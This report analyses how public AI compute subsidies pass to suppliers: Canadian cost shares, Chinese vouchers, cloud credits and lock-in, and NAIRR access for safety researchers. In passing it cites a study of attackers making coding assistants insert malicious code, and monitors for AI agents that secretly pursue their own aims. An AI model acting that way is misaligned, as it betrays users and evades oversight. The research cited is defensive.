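The fund paid for storage but not for data transfer or support plans. This stops suppliers from raising those fees at the state's expense, but gives them a reason to move the charges into the price of computing. Suppose a Canadian cloud provider charges C$30,000 for GPU time and C$3,000 for data transfer. The customer pays a third of the GPU charge and all of the transfer fee, or C$13,000, and the state pays C$20,000. If the provider drops the transfer fee and charges C$33,000 for GPU time, the customer pays C$11,000 and the state pays C$22,000. The provider could then raise its price slightly and the customer would still pay less than before.

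### When Canadian suppliers charge more

On 26 November 2026, the Canadian government raised the AI Compute Access Fund to C$1 billion and changed its terms. The fund now pays up to 80% of the bill at a Canadian-owned provider and up to 50% at others, according to BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access Fund* (2026). The government also announced more than C$52 million for another 45 companies, bringing the total to over C$118 million for 89 companies. The first new call is for health and life sciences.

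The gap between the two rates lets favoured suppliers charge more without losing customers. Suppose an hour of GPU time costs C$3.00 at a supplier in the lower tier, where the state pays half, so the user pays C$1.50. Under the first-phase rules, a supplier in the higher tier could charge C$4.50 and the user would still pay C$1.50, because the state would pay C$3.00. The table shows the highest price a higher-tier supplier could charge without the user paying more than at the C$3.00 supplier.

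| Rules | User's share at favoured supplier | User's share elsewhere | Highest price at favoured supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, until March 2027 | One third | One half | C$4.50 |
| First phase, from April 2027 | One third | All | C$9.00 |
| Since November 2026 | One fifth | One half | C$7.50 |

At C$7.50 an hour, the state pays C$6.00 instead of C$1.50. The extra C$4.50 goes to the favoured supplier, which may have to spend some of it on higher costs. A small Canadian cloud provider probably pays more for its chips than a hyperscaler does. If its costs are C$4.50 an hour higher, the supplier gains nothing, and the extra subsidy only covers the higher cost of producing the same computing.

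Competition should keep prices well below these limits, and in the first phase it probably did. Under the programme guide, a multinational's data centre counted as Canadian if the company had a registered Canadian entity and kept the infrastructure and data in the country. A hyperscaler that met those conditions got the same two-thirds rate as a local company, so the local company couldn't charge much more for the same service.

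The new rules favour Canadian ownership, which removes that check. At C$3.00 an hour, the user's cost at a foreign-owned data centre in Canada goes up from C$1.00 to C$1.50. At a Canadian-owned one it falls from C$1.00 to 60 cents. The Canadian-owned supplier could raise its price to C$5.00 and its existing customer would still pay only C$1.00. (Reports differ on what the lower rate covers. Faisal (2026), in *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute*, says it is for other providers based in Canada, while BetaKit mentions no such condition.)

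The limit on each award gives the heaviest users some reason to look for a good price. C$5 million of eligible costs covers 1.67 million GPU-hours at C$3.00 each but only 667,000 at C$7.50. At the higher price, a company that needs a million hours would pay full price for the last 333,000, so it might choose the cheaper supplier despite the lower subsidy.

The fund may also be large enough to raise prices at Canadian-owned clouds. About C$880 million is left to spend by March 2030, or roughly C$265 million a year. If recipients spent it all at Canadian-owned providers, those providers would receive about C$330 million a year, including the users' share. The limited supply of domestic computing was one reason for the fund, according to the programme guide. New data centres will eventually ease the shortage, but until then more of the money could go into higher prices.

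The government wants part of this to happen, because it hopes the higher rate will create demand for local providers (Stan, 2026, *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds*). But a startup that spends its grant at C$5.00 an hour gets 40% less computing for the same total bill than one that pays C$3.00.

Canada already collects most of the data needed to measure the seller's share, because companies must submit documents to claim their refunds. Before the November change, a Canadian-owned cloud and a hyperscaler's Canadian data centre both attracted a two-thirds rate, but the rates are now 80% and 50% respectively. A researcher could compare invoices for the same chip and contract length to see whether the price gap between the two kinds of supplier grew after the change. Prices that Canadian-owned clouds charge customers outside the fund would show whether those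 customers pay more too.

### Chinese cities and the chip shortage

In 2024, at least 17 Chinese city governments, including Shanghai's, promised computing vouchers to AI startups. The vouchers were typically worth $140,000 to $280,000 and paid for time in AI data centres, according to OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing 'vouchers' to its underpowered start-ups*, a summary of a press report. Some one-year H100 contracts elsewhere cost $2.50 an hour that spring. At that price, a $280,000 voucher would have bought 112,000 GPU-hours, or about 155 chips for a month. It presumably bought less in China, where American export controls had made these chips scarce.

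Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had limited rentals of their Nvidia GPUs, keeping most for themselves and important clients. Some startups had lost existing contracts. Charlie Chai, an analyst, objected that vouchers help with the cost of computing but not with the shortage.

Chai's objection is strongest if cloud companies keep their prices fixed. Suppose a cloud company's own AI team values an hour on a chip at $4.00, and startups can afford $3.00. The company keeps the chip. A voucher that pays half the bill lets a startup afford $6.00, but if the posted price stays at $3.00, the company still has no reason to rent out the chip, and the startup can't use its voucher. The startup gets the chip only if the price rises above $4.00. At $4.50, for example, the startup and the city would pay $2.25 each, but startups without vouchers would face the full $4.50.

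A price rise in China would therefore be hard to interpret, because part of it would cover the cost of diverting chips from the large companies' own projects and the rest would be profit. In the example, the company makes only 50 cents of profit from the $1.50 increase on a chip it would otherwise have used itself, but the full $1.50 on a chip it already rented out at $3.00.

Some government-run data centres also cut computing costs by 40% to 50% for AI companies that met strict conditions, according to Tom's Hardware's *China provides 'computing vouchers' for AI startups to train large language models*. A publicly run data centre can hold its price down during a shortage, but it then has to decide who gets the machines, so the benefit goes to the companies that meet its conditions.

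OODA Loop also mentions plans for subsidies to AI companies that use Chinese chips. Such a subsidy favours domestic chip makers, whereas India's auction mostly favours domestic cloud companies that buy foreign chips. Nvidia's H100s and H200s made up 77% of the 18,693 GPUs in India's first round, so much of what Indian suppliers receive goes to Nvidia. Money tied to Chinese chips is more likely to stay in China, but startups could lose some of the benefit if those chips are slower or harder to program.

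The 2024 figures are the voucher amounts cities promised, not the amounts startups spent. An unused voucher costs the city nothing and benefits nobody, so the seller's share of the subsidy has to be calculated from redeemed vouchers alone.

Invoices could also be misleading, because any scheme that refunds a percentage of a bill creates an incentive to inflate it. In a hypothetical case under a 30% cost share like Shanghai's, a startup with a real bill of ¥1 million should receive ¥300,000. If the supplier invoices ¥1.5 million and secretly returns the extra ¥500,000, the startup receives a subsidy of ¥450,000, and the two can split the additional ¥150,000. To an outside researcher, the inflated invoice would look like a price increase. Checking it against the data centre's record of hours used would help distinguish the two, unless the supplier had falsified both documents.

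For China, the most useful data would be each city's list of vouchers issued and redeemed, along with metered hours and the prices the same data centres charged other customers. If cities started their schemes at different times, a researcher could compare prices before and after each start. But suppliers sell computing across city boundaries, so a voucher scheme in Shanghai might raise prices in other cities too. A comparison between cities would then understate the scheme's effect on prices.

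## Cloud credits, their real value and lock-in

India and Canada subsidise AI computing by paying part of what suppliers charge. The main American scheme relies more on cloud credits, many donated by the companies that sell the computing. Donated credits cost taxpayers almost nothing at first, but the company may recover their cost if the researchers stay and pay it from their next grant.

### Public money and company gifts

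NSF launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in 2024. It offers American researchers and teachers computing time, datasets and AI models, and NSF says it has supported more than 800 research projects. NSF is now setting up an operations centre to turn the pilot into a lasting programme. The centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, will run NAIRR's website, coordinate suppliers and train users. NSF's announcement doesn't give the centre's budget, and its overview of NAIRR lists companies' pledges but no total budget.

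In that overview, NSF gives dollar values for some of the pledges, totaling about $57 million. Microsoft and Nvidia account for $50 million of that total. Microsoft pledged $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud, and Nvidia pledged $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing on its DGX Cloud. OpenAI offered researchers up to $1 million in credits for using its models. Amazon promised credits for at least 20 projects without naming an amount. Voltage Park put no dollar value on its million GPU-hours, which NSF says are on Nvidia's H100 chips.

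NSF also pays for commercial cloud computing through CloudBank, a broker that the San Diego centre runs with partners at Berkeley and the University of Washington. NSF awarded $20 million for CloudBank's second phase, which should support about 500 projects a year for five years, or $8,000 per project. The award has since grown to $37 million, according to HigherGov, a site that tracks federal awards, or about $14,800 per project if the number of projects stays the same. Some of this presumably pays for CloudBank's own staff and training, but researchers can also bring cloud money from other NSF grants.

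The companies' gifts are larger than the public award to CloudBank when valued at prices the companies chose.

### From the funder to the bill

A research group can request public cloud money in an NSF grant proposal or apply for it through NAIRR. The group chooses a cloud company and uses its machines, while CloudBank holds the money and receives the bills. *NSF CloudBank*, a University of Central Florida page for its researchers, promises "no invoices for researchers to pay". The group may still look for cheap machines because its budget is fixed.

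When a company donates cloud credits, it receives no payment for them. CloudBank also provides access to these credits, so its public grant pays part of the cost of distributing them.

A cloud company that receives public money earns its profit margin immediately, while a company that donates credits gains only later, and only if some of the researchers become paying customers or the gift brings another benefit, such as good publicity.

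Overhead charges also affect who gains. American universities usually charge research grants a percentage for buildings and administration, but NSF waives this charge on money that goes through CloudBank, as AWS tells researchers on its blog. Google advises applicants to put the keyword "CloudAccess" in their proposals so that the money goes to CloudBank instead of their university.

Suppose a university adds 50% to the cost of computing for overheads. A $15,000 grant then buys $10,000 of computing through the university, or $15,000 through CloudBank, where the overheads are waived. The group gets 50% more computing and the cloud company makes 50% more sales, so cloud companies have good reason to advertise the waiver. The university loses $5,000, although it may still have to provide the group with offices and support.

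### What a $100,000 credit is worth

Suppose a cloud company donates a $100,000 credit to a researcher and deducts its list price of $10 for each GPU-hour. The credit covers 10,000 hours. If the researcher could rent similar machines elsewhere for $3 an hour, those hours are worth at most $30,000 to them.

Credits usually also have a time limit. Unused balances then lapse, according to *Cloud infrastructure services* (2025), a provisional report by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator. If the researcher uses only four fifths of the credit before it expires, it is worth $24,000.

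The donor's cost depends on whether it has spare machines. If it does, it may spend only 60 cents an hour on extra electricity and support. If its machines are full, it gives up what another customer would have paid, say $4 an hour after discounts.

| Measure of the same gift | GPU-hours | Price per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced value | 10,000 | $10.00 | $100,000 |
| Cost of the same hours elsewhere | 10,000 | $3.00 | $30,000 |
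| Same, after a fifth of the credit lapses | 8,000 | $3.00 | $24,000 |
| Donor's cost if machines are idle | 8,000 | $0.60 | $4,800 |
| Donor's cost if machines are full | 8,000 | $4.00 | $32,000 |

When machines are idle, cloud credits cost the donor about a fifth of what the researcher gains, so donating them is an efficient way to help. During a shortage, the credits cost the donor more than they are worth to the researcher. Companies therefore probably give more freely when they have spare capacity, which is also when researchers can rent machines cheaply.

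The million H100 hours Voltage Park pledged would cost about $2.7 million at specialist clouds' October 2026 prices, but $11 million at Google's list price. A pledge in hours of a named chip is much easier to value than a pledge in dollars.

The $24,000 could still be too high, because a group that received this much in cash might prefer to hire a student. It could also be too low if the donor's cloud has better storage or technical help than the cheaper one.

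Universities can also get discounts without credits. Internet2, which negotiates for American universities, offers them a Google Cloud discount with no minimum spending (*Save cost, manage risk, and deploy optimized services quickly*). If a group could get 10% off anyway, a $10,000 credit that it must spend at list price saves it only $9,000.

A broker could get larger discounts by reserving machines for a long period and sharing them among many short projects. CloudBank (2019) listed this among its possible future services. If the broker kept the machines busy, pooling could cut the price by 44% to 66%, based on Amazon's discount for reserving a machine with eight H100s.

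Who benefits from unused credits depends on who paid for them. If a funder bought the credits in advance, the cloud company keeps the money without supplying the computing. If the company donated them, it has given less than it announced. A funder that pays only for the hours researchers use can spend the remainder on someone else. Expiry dates may also cause waste that doesn't show up as an unused balance, because a group whose credits are about to expire gives up nothing by running jobs of little value.

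Finally, a credit is worthless if the machines are unavailable. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) cites a US government investigation that found one hyperscaler had given a startup lower priority for scarce chips in order to serve a large AI partner. A research group using donated credits is an even less valuable customer than a startup, at least in the short run.

A funder that bought the $100,000 credit in this example at list price would be paying for computing available elsewhere for $30,000. If the machines would otherwise have been idle, the cloud company would have over 95% of the money left after the direct cost of the hours used, though it would also have to pay for the machines out of that.

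### How a group gets tied to one cloud

A group with a new credit starts by uploading its data, and hyperscalers charge no separate fee for the upload. Its code may come to depend on services that only this cloud sells, such as a particular database or a tool for managing training runs. The group's members learn how the cloud works and teach new students. By the time the credit runs out, the group has more data and code than when it chose the cloud.

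When its credits run out, a customer can start paying or leave. Ramzanali lists the costs of leaving, including retraining staff, rewriting code and egress fees. The paper also quotes the French competition authority's observation that customers receive credits while they are "making long-term structural choices".

Suppose a group has 100 terabytes of data with a cloud provider that charges an egress fee of 8 cents per gigabyte. Moving the data costs $8,000. Adapting and testing the code takes an engineer three weeks at $2,500 a week, or $7,500, so leaving the provider costs $15,500 in total.

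If another cloud is $1 per GPU-hour cheaper, the group needs to use at least 15,500 more GPU-hours to make the move worthwhile. Four GPUs running constantly would use that many in a little over five months. A group that only wants to train one more small model the size of Pythia-1B, which takes about 1,728 GPU-hours, should stay unless the other cloud is almost $9 per GPU-hour cheaper.

Lock-in is strongest for groups with a lot of data and little computing left to do, but the cloud company has the least money to gain from them. A group about to start a large training run is more profitable to keep but can more easily afford to leave.

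### Low prices first, higher prices later

Economists' basic model of switching costs has two periods. In the first, cloud providers compete for customers who haven't yet chosen one. In the second, each provider can charge its existing customers more, up to the point where they would leave.

Let c be the cost of supplying a GPU-hour and k the most that a cloud can add per hour without losing a customer. The later price is then c + k. If a fraction r of customers stay for the second period, and all who stay use as many hours as before, competition pushes the first price down to:

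c − r × k

With a cost of $2.00 and k of 60 cents, the later price is $2.60. If every customer stays, the first price is $1.40, so a customer who buys one hour in each period pays $4.00 in total, the same as without lock-in. Ignoring interest, the early discount equals the profit the company later makes from that customer.

If only half the customers stay, the first price is $1.70, and those who stay pay for the bargain given to those who leave. Cloud credits let a company offer new customers this kind of bargain without cutting its posted price for everyone.

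In this model, competition protects customers as a whole, but it may not protect taxpayers. Suppose a company donates credits to a research group, which then stays with that company and pays the higher price from an NSF grant. The group received the credits, but taxpayers repay the company for them. If the same funder paid in both periods, the discount and the later charge would cancel out.

A funder that pays for the first period itself does worse if it doesn't ask for the discount. Suppose it buys a group 1,000 GPU-hours from one cloud company at $2.00 each, which is the company's cost, and the group later buys another 1,000 at $2.60 because it is locked in. The company makes $600 from the lock-in, or 30 cents for each dollar of the original subsidy. If the funder had made cloud companies bid for the group, they should have offered up to $600 off the first purchase.

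In practice, cloud providers don't seem to compete away all the later profit. The summary of the CMA's final decision, *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), reports that Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for several years. If competition for new customers had been as strong as in the model, their returns should have been close to normal. But some of the excess may come from other advantages, such as the companies' size and Microsoft's control over its business software.

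### What startups do with their credits

Startups receive much larger credits than most researchers. In October 2024, Amazon offered startups up to $100,000, plus another $300,000 for AI. Microsoft offered up to $150,000, and Google up to $350,000 for AI startups.

Small cloud companies told the CMA they couldn't match such offers. One of them, Civo, said a large cloud provider had offered a customer of a smaller rival three years of free computing to switch. Civo argued that customers rarely come back after their credits run out because leaving is slow and expensive.

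Interviews with customers were more mixed. Some startups planned to leave their cloud provider once their credits ended. One used IBM's cloud for six months and then moved to Google, which offered it $300,000 over two years if it moved everything. Others used several clouds at once to collect credits from each. These startups seem to have gained from competition between providers, but the interviews can't show how common they were. Those that planned to leave may also have found it harder than they expected.

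The CMA decided that credits were not harming competition, but could if they became larger or companies offered them more widely. An earlier British study had found that credits were worth a tenth to a fifteenth as much as the discounts customers got for promising to spend a certain amount. Google supports a startup group that defended credits, while its cloud business belongs to a coalition that called the largest providers' credits anti-competitive.

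AI companies have since made the offers larger. In April 2024 Amazon let startups spend its credits on other companies' AI models, including those of Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested. Howard Wright, then Amazon's head of startups, said the credits would bring Anthropic revenue and added, "We are unapologetic about that" (The Daily Upside, *Amazon Uses AI Race to Boost its Cloud Clout*).

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were also giving credits to startups, including $500,000 for each Y Combinator company. OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in research credits to NAIRR, which would cover only two companies at that rate.

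To illustrate the motive, suppose a $500,000 credit costs an AI company $200,000 to honour, and one startup in ten becomes a major customer. The company breaks even if that customer brings in $2 million of profit. A successful startup could spend far more than that, but few academic groups ever will, which may explain why companies offer academics less.

Startups should be able to switch providers more easily with these credits than with cloud credits, because a startup that only sends queries to a model can often try a rival's model without moving its data or renting new machines. It still has to check that its product works as well with the new model, which takes longer if it has trained the first model on its own data or tuned its instructions to that model. The CMA's decision came before the 2026 offers, so it isn't evidence that credits of this size are harmless.

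### Making it cheaper to leave

Less than 1% of customers switch clouds each year, according to the CMA. Many of the others may be happy with their provider, so this figure alone doesn't prove lock-in. But the CMA also found that many customers think switching costs more than it is worth. Egress fees most affect small customers and those with a lot of stored data, including many research groups.

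The CMA's inquiry group recommended investigating whether to place Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses under Britain's strictest rules for digital companies. In March 2026 the regulator chose to rely for the time being on voluntary changes, described in its *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Both companies agreed not to charge egress fees to British customers who are switching providers, and to give them at least 180 days to finish, up from 90 at Amazon and 60 at Microsoft. Customers who use several clouds at once would pay no more than cost to move data between them.

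According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *CMA announces actions on business software and cloud services*, these steps are not binding commitments to the regulator. But both companies promised to write them into customers' contracts, so customers should be able to enforce them.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud switching* that by October the companies had dropped the fees and started connecting their data centres directly to their rivals', beginning with Google's. The CMA now wants them to make it easier to manage users' logins across clouds. It plans another review in spring 2027 and may still open a full investigation.

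The European Union's Data Act has applied to cloud companies since September 2025. Microsoft responded by charging customers in the EU and Britain no more than its own costs for moving data between clouds. Amazon published the export formats for each of its more than 200 services, so customers can check whether another cloud will accept their data before they store much of it with Amazon.

Free switching would cut the cost of leaving in the earlier example from $15,500 to $7,500. The remaining $7,500 is labour, which egress rules don't affect. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce this cost too, at least to some degree. A tool that rewrites code for another cloud in a day would reduce lock-in almost as much as ending egress fees would.

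A research group may not qualify for free switching even where a provider offers it. According to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*, Amazon's programme covered customers who were leaving altogether or giving up a whole service, but possibly not those moving a single workload. Moving one project out of a shared university account may therefore not count as switching. The 180-day offer applies to British customers, so it doesn't help most groups in NAIRR.

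Lower switching costs should also make credits smaller, because companies will pay less to attract customers they can't keep. In the two-period model, groups that always planned to leave would lose a discount, while groups that stay would pay less later. If competition for new customers is weak, customers as a whole gain, because the upfront credits returned only part of the companies' later profit.

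### Can researchers move more easily?

Some features of research make it easier to leave a cloud. Researchers can put their code in a container, which packages a program with the other software it needs to run. Many also use open-source tools such as PyTorch, which run on all the large clouds. Projects often end with a paper, and the group can then start its next project elsewhere.

Suppose the group in the earlier example uses a container and needs only two days to move, at a cost of $1,000. It also works with public data, which it can download again from the original source instead of paying an egress fee. Leaving would then cost $1,000 instead of $15,500. If the group needs another 5,000 GPU-hours, its cloud can charge only 20 cents an hour more than a rival before switching saves money, compared with $3.10 in the earlier example.

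That is a best case, because a group that collects its own data, such as scans or recordings, can't download it again from elsewhere. Code written for a cloud company's own chips, such as Amazon's Trainium, also takes more work to move. Some credit schemes, such as Google's for universities, push researchers to use a cloud's distinctive features.

Most American research universities already use several cloud providers. *Heads in the Clouds* (Fiebig, Gürses and colleagues, 2021) used internet address records to identify universities with at least one system hosted by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Between January 2015 and June 2021, the share of American research universities using all three rose from 30% to 83%. Over the same period, the share of German universities using at least one rose from 2% to about half. In France, a third used at least one by June 2021.

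A university that uses three clouds probably has staff who can help a research group move between them. But the study counts administrative systems along with research computing, and it shows whether a university used a cloud but not how much it spent there. A group could still have all its data with one company. In Germany, much of the late increase came from Microsoft's office and messaging software, which has little to do with renting GPUs.

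CloudBank should make moving between clouds easier because researchers can use several providers through one broker. A group whose public money runs out on one cloud can spend its next award on another without setting up new billing. Donated credits don't offer this flexibility because they can only be spent on the donor's cloud.

The interviews in the CMA's report are about startups, so they can't show what academics do when their credits end. When more good projects apply for Azure credits than the gift can cover, NAIRR could choose among them by lottery. Two years later, a researcher could use CloudBank's records to help check whether the winners spent more of their new grants on Azure than the losers did, and what prices they paid. If the winners didn't spend more on Azure, the gift had probably not locked them in.

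Containers don't help groups that depend on a closed commercial model. In a presentation before NAIRR began, CloudBank reported that its users had spent roughly $50,000 each on two categories: OpenAI's models through Azure, and virtual machines (rented servers). Switching to another company's model takes few code changes, but a group halfway through an experiment may have to keep paying for the original model or start the experiment again.

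## Whether safety and public-interest researchers benefit

A scheme can pay a fair price for computing and still give the hours to people it wasn't mainly meant for. Many funders want to reach safety researchers, including those who test what AI systems can do or study how they work internally (interpretability). They also want to reach researchers who study AI's effects on society without a commercial aim. America's NAIRR pilot is a good test because its organisers put safety first when they opened it in 2024.

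### How much of the compute they get

The NAIRR Pilot's first call for projects listed aims such as testing AI systems, making models easier to interpret and protecting them from attack. Projects in areas such as healthcare came second. The priorities have since broadened. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) lists six focus areas, one of which combines interpretability, security and trust with AI methods for scientific discovery.

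Nobody seems to have published the share of NAIRR's computing that goes to safety research, though someone could work it out from the project titles, abstracts and resources listed on NAIRR's website. For now there are only examples. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) mentions work on the safety of language models and on privacy, but also on permafrost, aquatic science and crop pests. Of the five projects that NSF describes in its two-year review, one shows how attackers could make coding assistants insert malicious code, another will let researchers examine language models' internal computations, and a third tests how well models can untie knots. NSF presumably chose these five to show NAIRR's range, so we can't infer the share from them.

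A proper count of safety projects would depend on how broadly safety is defined. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* notes that terms such as "trustworthy AI" and "safe AI" have no precise definition. The US government's usage covers privacy and bias as well as safety and interpretability, so a hospital project that protects patients' data might count.

A field's share of projects could also differ a lot from its share of computing. In *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) show applicants two sample requests that they rate as excellent. One asks for $16,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, and the other asks for 50,000 GPU-hours, worth about $137,000 at the average H100 price of October 2026, plus time on other chips. Safety researchers who only send queries to a model need something closer to the first.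 If a fifth of projects were about safety and each used a third as much computing as the others, they would get only 8% of the total.

NSF's older and larger computing programme, ACCESS, has the same gap in its data. At the time of *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*, more than half of ACCESS requests involved AI methods, but these included requests from scientists who use AI to study something else.

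### Requests and awards

*Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reports that after its first year, NAIRR had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects. That is an approval rate of about 58%, or higher if some requests were still under review.

Computing hours are scarcer than this rate suggests. Applicants had asked for nearly 100 million GPU-hours by early 2025, according to *One Year In*, a post by OpenMined, a nonprofit that contributes privacy software to NAIRR. The federally supported machines in Michael and Middelkoop's slides have about 3,500 Nvidia GPUs, which would have to run nonstop for more than three years to supply that many hours. Some of the machines also serve ACCESS.

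But some applicants request far more than they can justify. Another sample request, which the slides use as a warning, is for 18,000 hours on four-GPU machines, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The experiments cited to support it add up to 5,600 GPU-hours at most. NAIRR can also approve a project but give it less compute than requested, so the approval rate doesn't show how much of the need NAIRR met.

OpenMined reports that 69% of requests came from the most research-intensive universities, 22% from other universities and colleges, and 5% from nonprofits. These are shares of requests, so they don't show whether reviewers favoured one group over another. If few nonprofits get awards, one reason may be that few apply.

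### Getting an award

NAIRR applicants must work through an eligible organisation in the United States and apply from an institutional email address, which rules out unaffiliated researchers. Canada's fund is stricter, since universities and nonprofits can take part only as a company's partners.

A full NAIRR request takes up to three pages. Reviewers want to see how the applicant calculated each number, evidence that the team has worked at a similar scale, and a plan to start immediately. These requirements help prevent waste, but they favour groups that have already had access to a large machine. Newcomers can first ask for a start-up award, which lasts up to three months. They only need to fill in an online form and can attach a one-page document if they wish.

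Allen and Taufer point out that preparing proposals takes researchers time even when they fail, and that poorer institutions have fewer staff to help. If each request takes 20 hours and 58% succeed, researchers collectively spend about 34 hours per successful request. That is little work for 50,000 GPU-hours but a lot for a few hundred dollars of model credits.

NAIRR gives research groups machine time and credits, so they don't pay for that computing. Under India's cost share, users pay at least 60%. An H100 cost ₹102 an hour after the first auction, so 5,000 GPU-hours would cost a group ₹510,000, or about $5,900. Unlike a company, a research group with no cloud budget can't recover that money from customers.

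Delays matter more for safety research than for most science. NAIRR promises a decision on a full request within three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks. By then, a newer AI model could have replaced the newly released one a group wanted to test. Start-up requests get an answer within two weeks, which should be fast enough for a small test.

Award conditions can also exclude some work. Under NAIRR's first call, "all project results must be open and publishable". This rule stops companies from using public machines for private research, but it is awkward for a team that finds a way to make a model help with a serious crime and would rather tell only the developer. Donors can also limit the topic. In NSF's list of pledges, Anthropic offers access to its Claude model to ten researchers working on climate change, so a safety researcher couldn't use that offer to test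 Claude.

### What an award does and doesn't authorise

A researcher who wins access to an AI system may still not be allowed to use it, because their university has its own rules on software, data and student participation. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) calls this the "authorization gap".

Lavinda collected 15 programmes that offer AI access to academic and nonprofit researchers, and saved their public pages on 19 September 2026. Ten met the study's conditions, which were that a programme offered advanced models or computing meant for AI, was open to these researchers, published its terms, and was taking applications or planned to. Of the other five, three had closed, and two were general cloud-credit programmes, from Google and Amazon, whose pages didn't explicitly mention AI.

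Lavinda then used AI models to code each programme twice against ten questions, such as who can apply, how long access lasts and who is liable for its use. Neither round used the other's answers.

The study looked for hidden requirements that only an institution could meet and found only three across all ten programmes. Nine programmes explained who could apply, but six didn't say how long access lasted, seven reported no measure of use or results, and between five and seven didn't say who was liable.

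The table's last column shows, for each round of coding, whether a researcher might need something more from their institution before using the award as intended.

| Programme | What it gives | Stated length | Further step needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Credits | One year | No / unclear |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Seats | Not stated | Possibly / possibly |
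| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Credits | Not stated | Unclear / possibly |
| Claude Team Plan for Scientists | Seats | One year | Yes / possibly |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Credits | Not stated | Unclear / unclear |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Mixed | One year, or about half for high-risk uses | Unclear / possibly |
| NAIRR Pilot | Computing | Not stated | Unclear / unclear |
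| University of Toronto Claude credits | Credits | One year | No / no |
| Connecticut AI Alliance | Credits | Not stated | Unclear / possibly |
| Stanford HAI Google Cloud credits | Credits | Not stated | Unclear / unclear |

Lavinda concludes that eight or nine of the ten programmes don't establish a clear path from award to use. This sounds worse than the evidence warrants. Only one of the 20 verdicts is a definite yes, and the verdicts matched across the two rounds for only five programmes. The results also depend on which pages Lavinda saved. The study records no length for NAIRR awards, but according to NAIRR's training slides, researchers must use them within 12 months.

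The second part of the study follows one award, a 25-seat AI workspace that Lavinda won for a research team at an American university. University policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public or unrestricted scientific information, and what approval this would need. The system issued a ticket, but nobody had replied 18 days later or by the time the paper came out.

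This case shows how a company can count 25 seats as awarded while the intended team has no permission to use them. If clearance took three months and the award lasted a year, the team would lose a quarter of it. One case can't show how common such delays are, especially when the person waiting wrote the account. A small nonprofit can probably approve its own use much faster, so the problem may mainly affect universities.

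Lavinda suggests that programmes report how many awards researchers use, how long researchers take to start using them, and whether they are still using them after, say, 90 days. Those figures would also help to value donated credits.

### Access to models and access to chips

Seven of Lavinda's ten programmes give access to an AI company's models, including Toronto's, which provides credits for Claude. This suits researchers studying how a commercial model behaves, for example whether it gives dangerous advice. But the access doesn't include the model's weights, so many interpretability and training studies need chips and an open model instead.

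*Hubble* (2025) studies how language models memorise text. This required training new models, some with chosen passages inserted into their training data and some without. Training one of the larger models, with about 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) took 7,620 GPU-hours. At the average H100 price in October 2026, that would cost about $21,000, or $42,000 for a pair with and without the insertions. The typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, who has four GPUs, would need about 79 days of nonstop computing to train each model if the chips were equally fast. The NAIRR Pilot says its support made Hubble possible, which seems plausible at that scale.

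OpenAI's pledge of up to $1 million in model credits is the only NAIRR pledge with a dollar value that is meant specifically for research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts. It makes up less than 2% of the roughly $57 million in pledges for which NSF gives a dollar value. Safety researchers can also apply for the general credits, so their share could be much higher. But not all OpenAI access through NAIRR goes to safety research. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes a Michigan team that used it to look for energy-storage materials.

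A million dollars of credits would cover about 62 requests like the $16,000 sample, which was for a public data service with a million users a month. (The service's monthly cost is listed as $1,335 in the slides, but the prices given there add up to $1,375.) Many safety tests would need fewer queries than this service, so the pledge could support a good number of small studies.

The largest safety-specific support comes as grants. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems follow human intent and remain under human control. It has since made its first 60 awards, and its total funding has reached £27 million, an average of £450,000 per award. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that backers include Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic, and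 that OpenAI committed about £5.6 million. A second round was due to offer between £50,000 and £1 million per project.

An earlier round of the AI Safety Fund gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors to detect AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims. The monitors work without access to a model's internal workings, so the project may need model credits more than chips.

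Nonprofits also donate some computing time. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains open models, pledged 100,000 GPU-hours through NAIRR, worth about $274,000 at October's H100 price. The pledge is for training a model for scientific research, so safety researchers benefit only if they want to study that model.

### Whether compute is the main obstacle

NSF offers no comparison with unsuccessful applicants to support its view that NAIRR enabled otherwise impossible research. By April 2025, NAIRR had turned down or not yet approved roughly 250 requests. Checking how many of those projects went ahead anyway would be an easy first test of that view, though an imperfect one, because reviewers choose teams that are already well prepared.

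The need for extra computing probably varies with the kind of study. Hubble would have been hard to run on a few university GPUs, but a study that sends $2,000 worth of queries to a commercial model might well have gone ahead on a grant or a credit card.

For many safety projects, staff cost more than computing. At the $2,500 a week used earlier, an engineer costs $130,000 a year, which would pay for six of the larger Hubble training runs. The Alignment Project's smallest second-round grant, £50,000 (about $67,000), would pay for three of those runs or about six months of the engineer's time. A cash grant lets the group choose between staff and computing.

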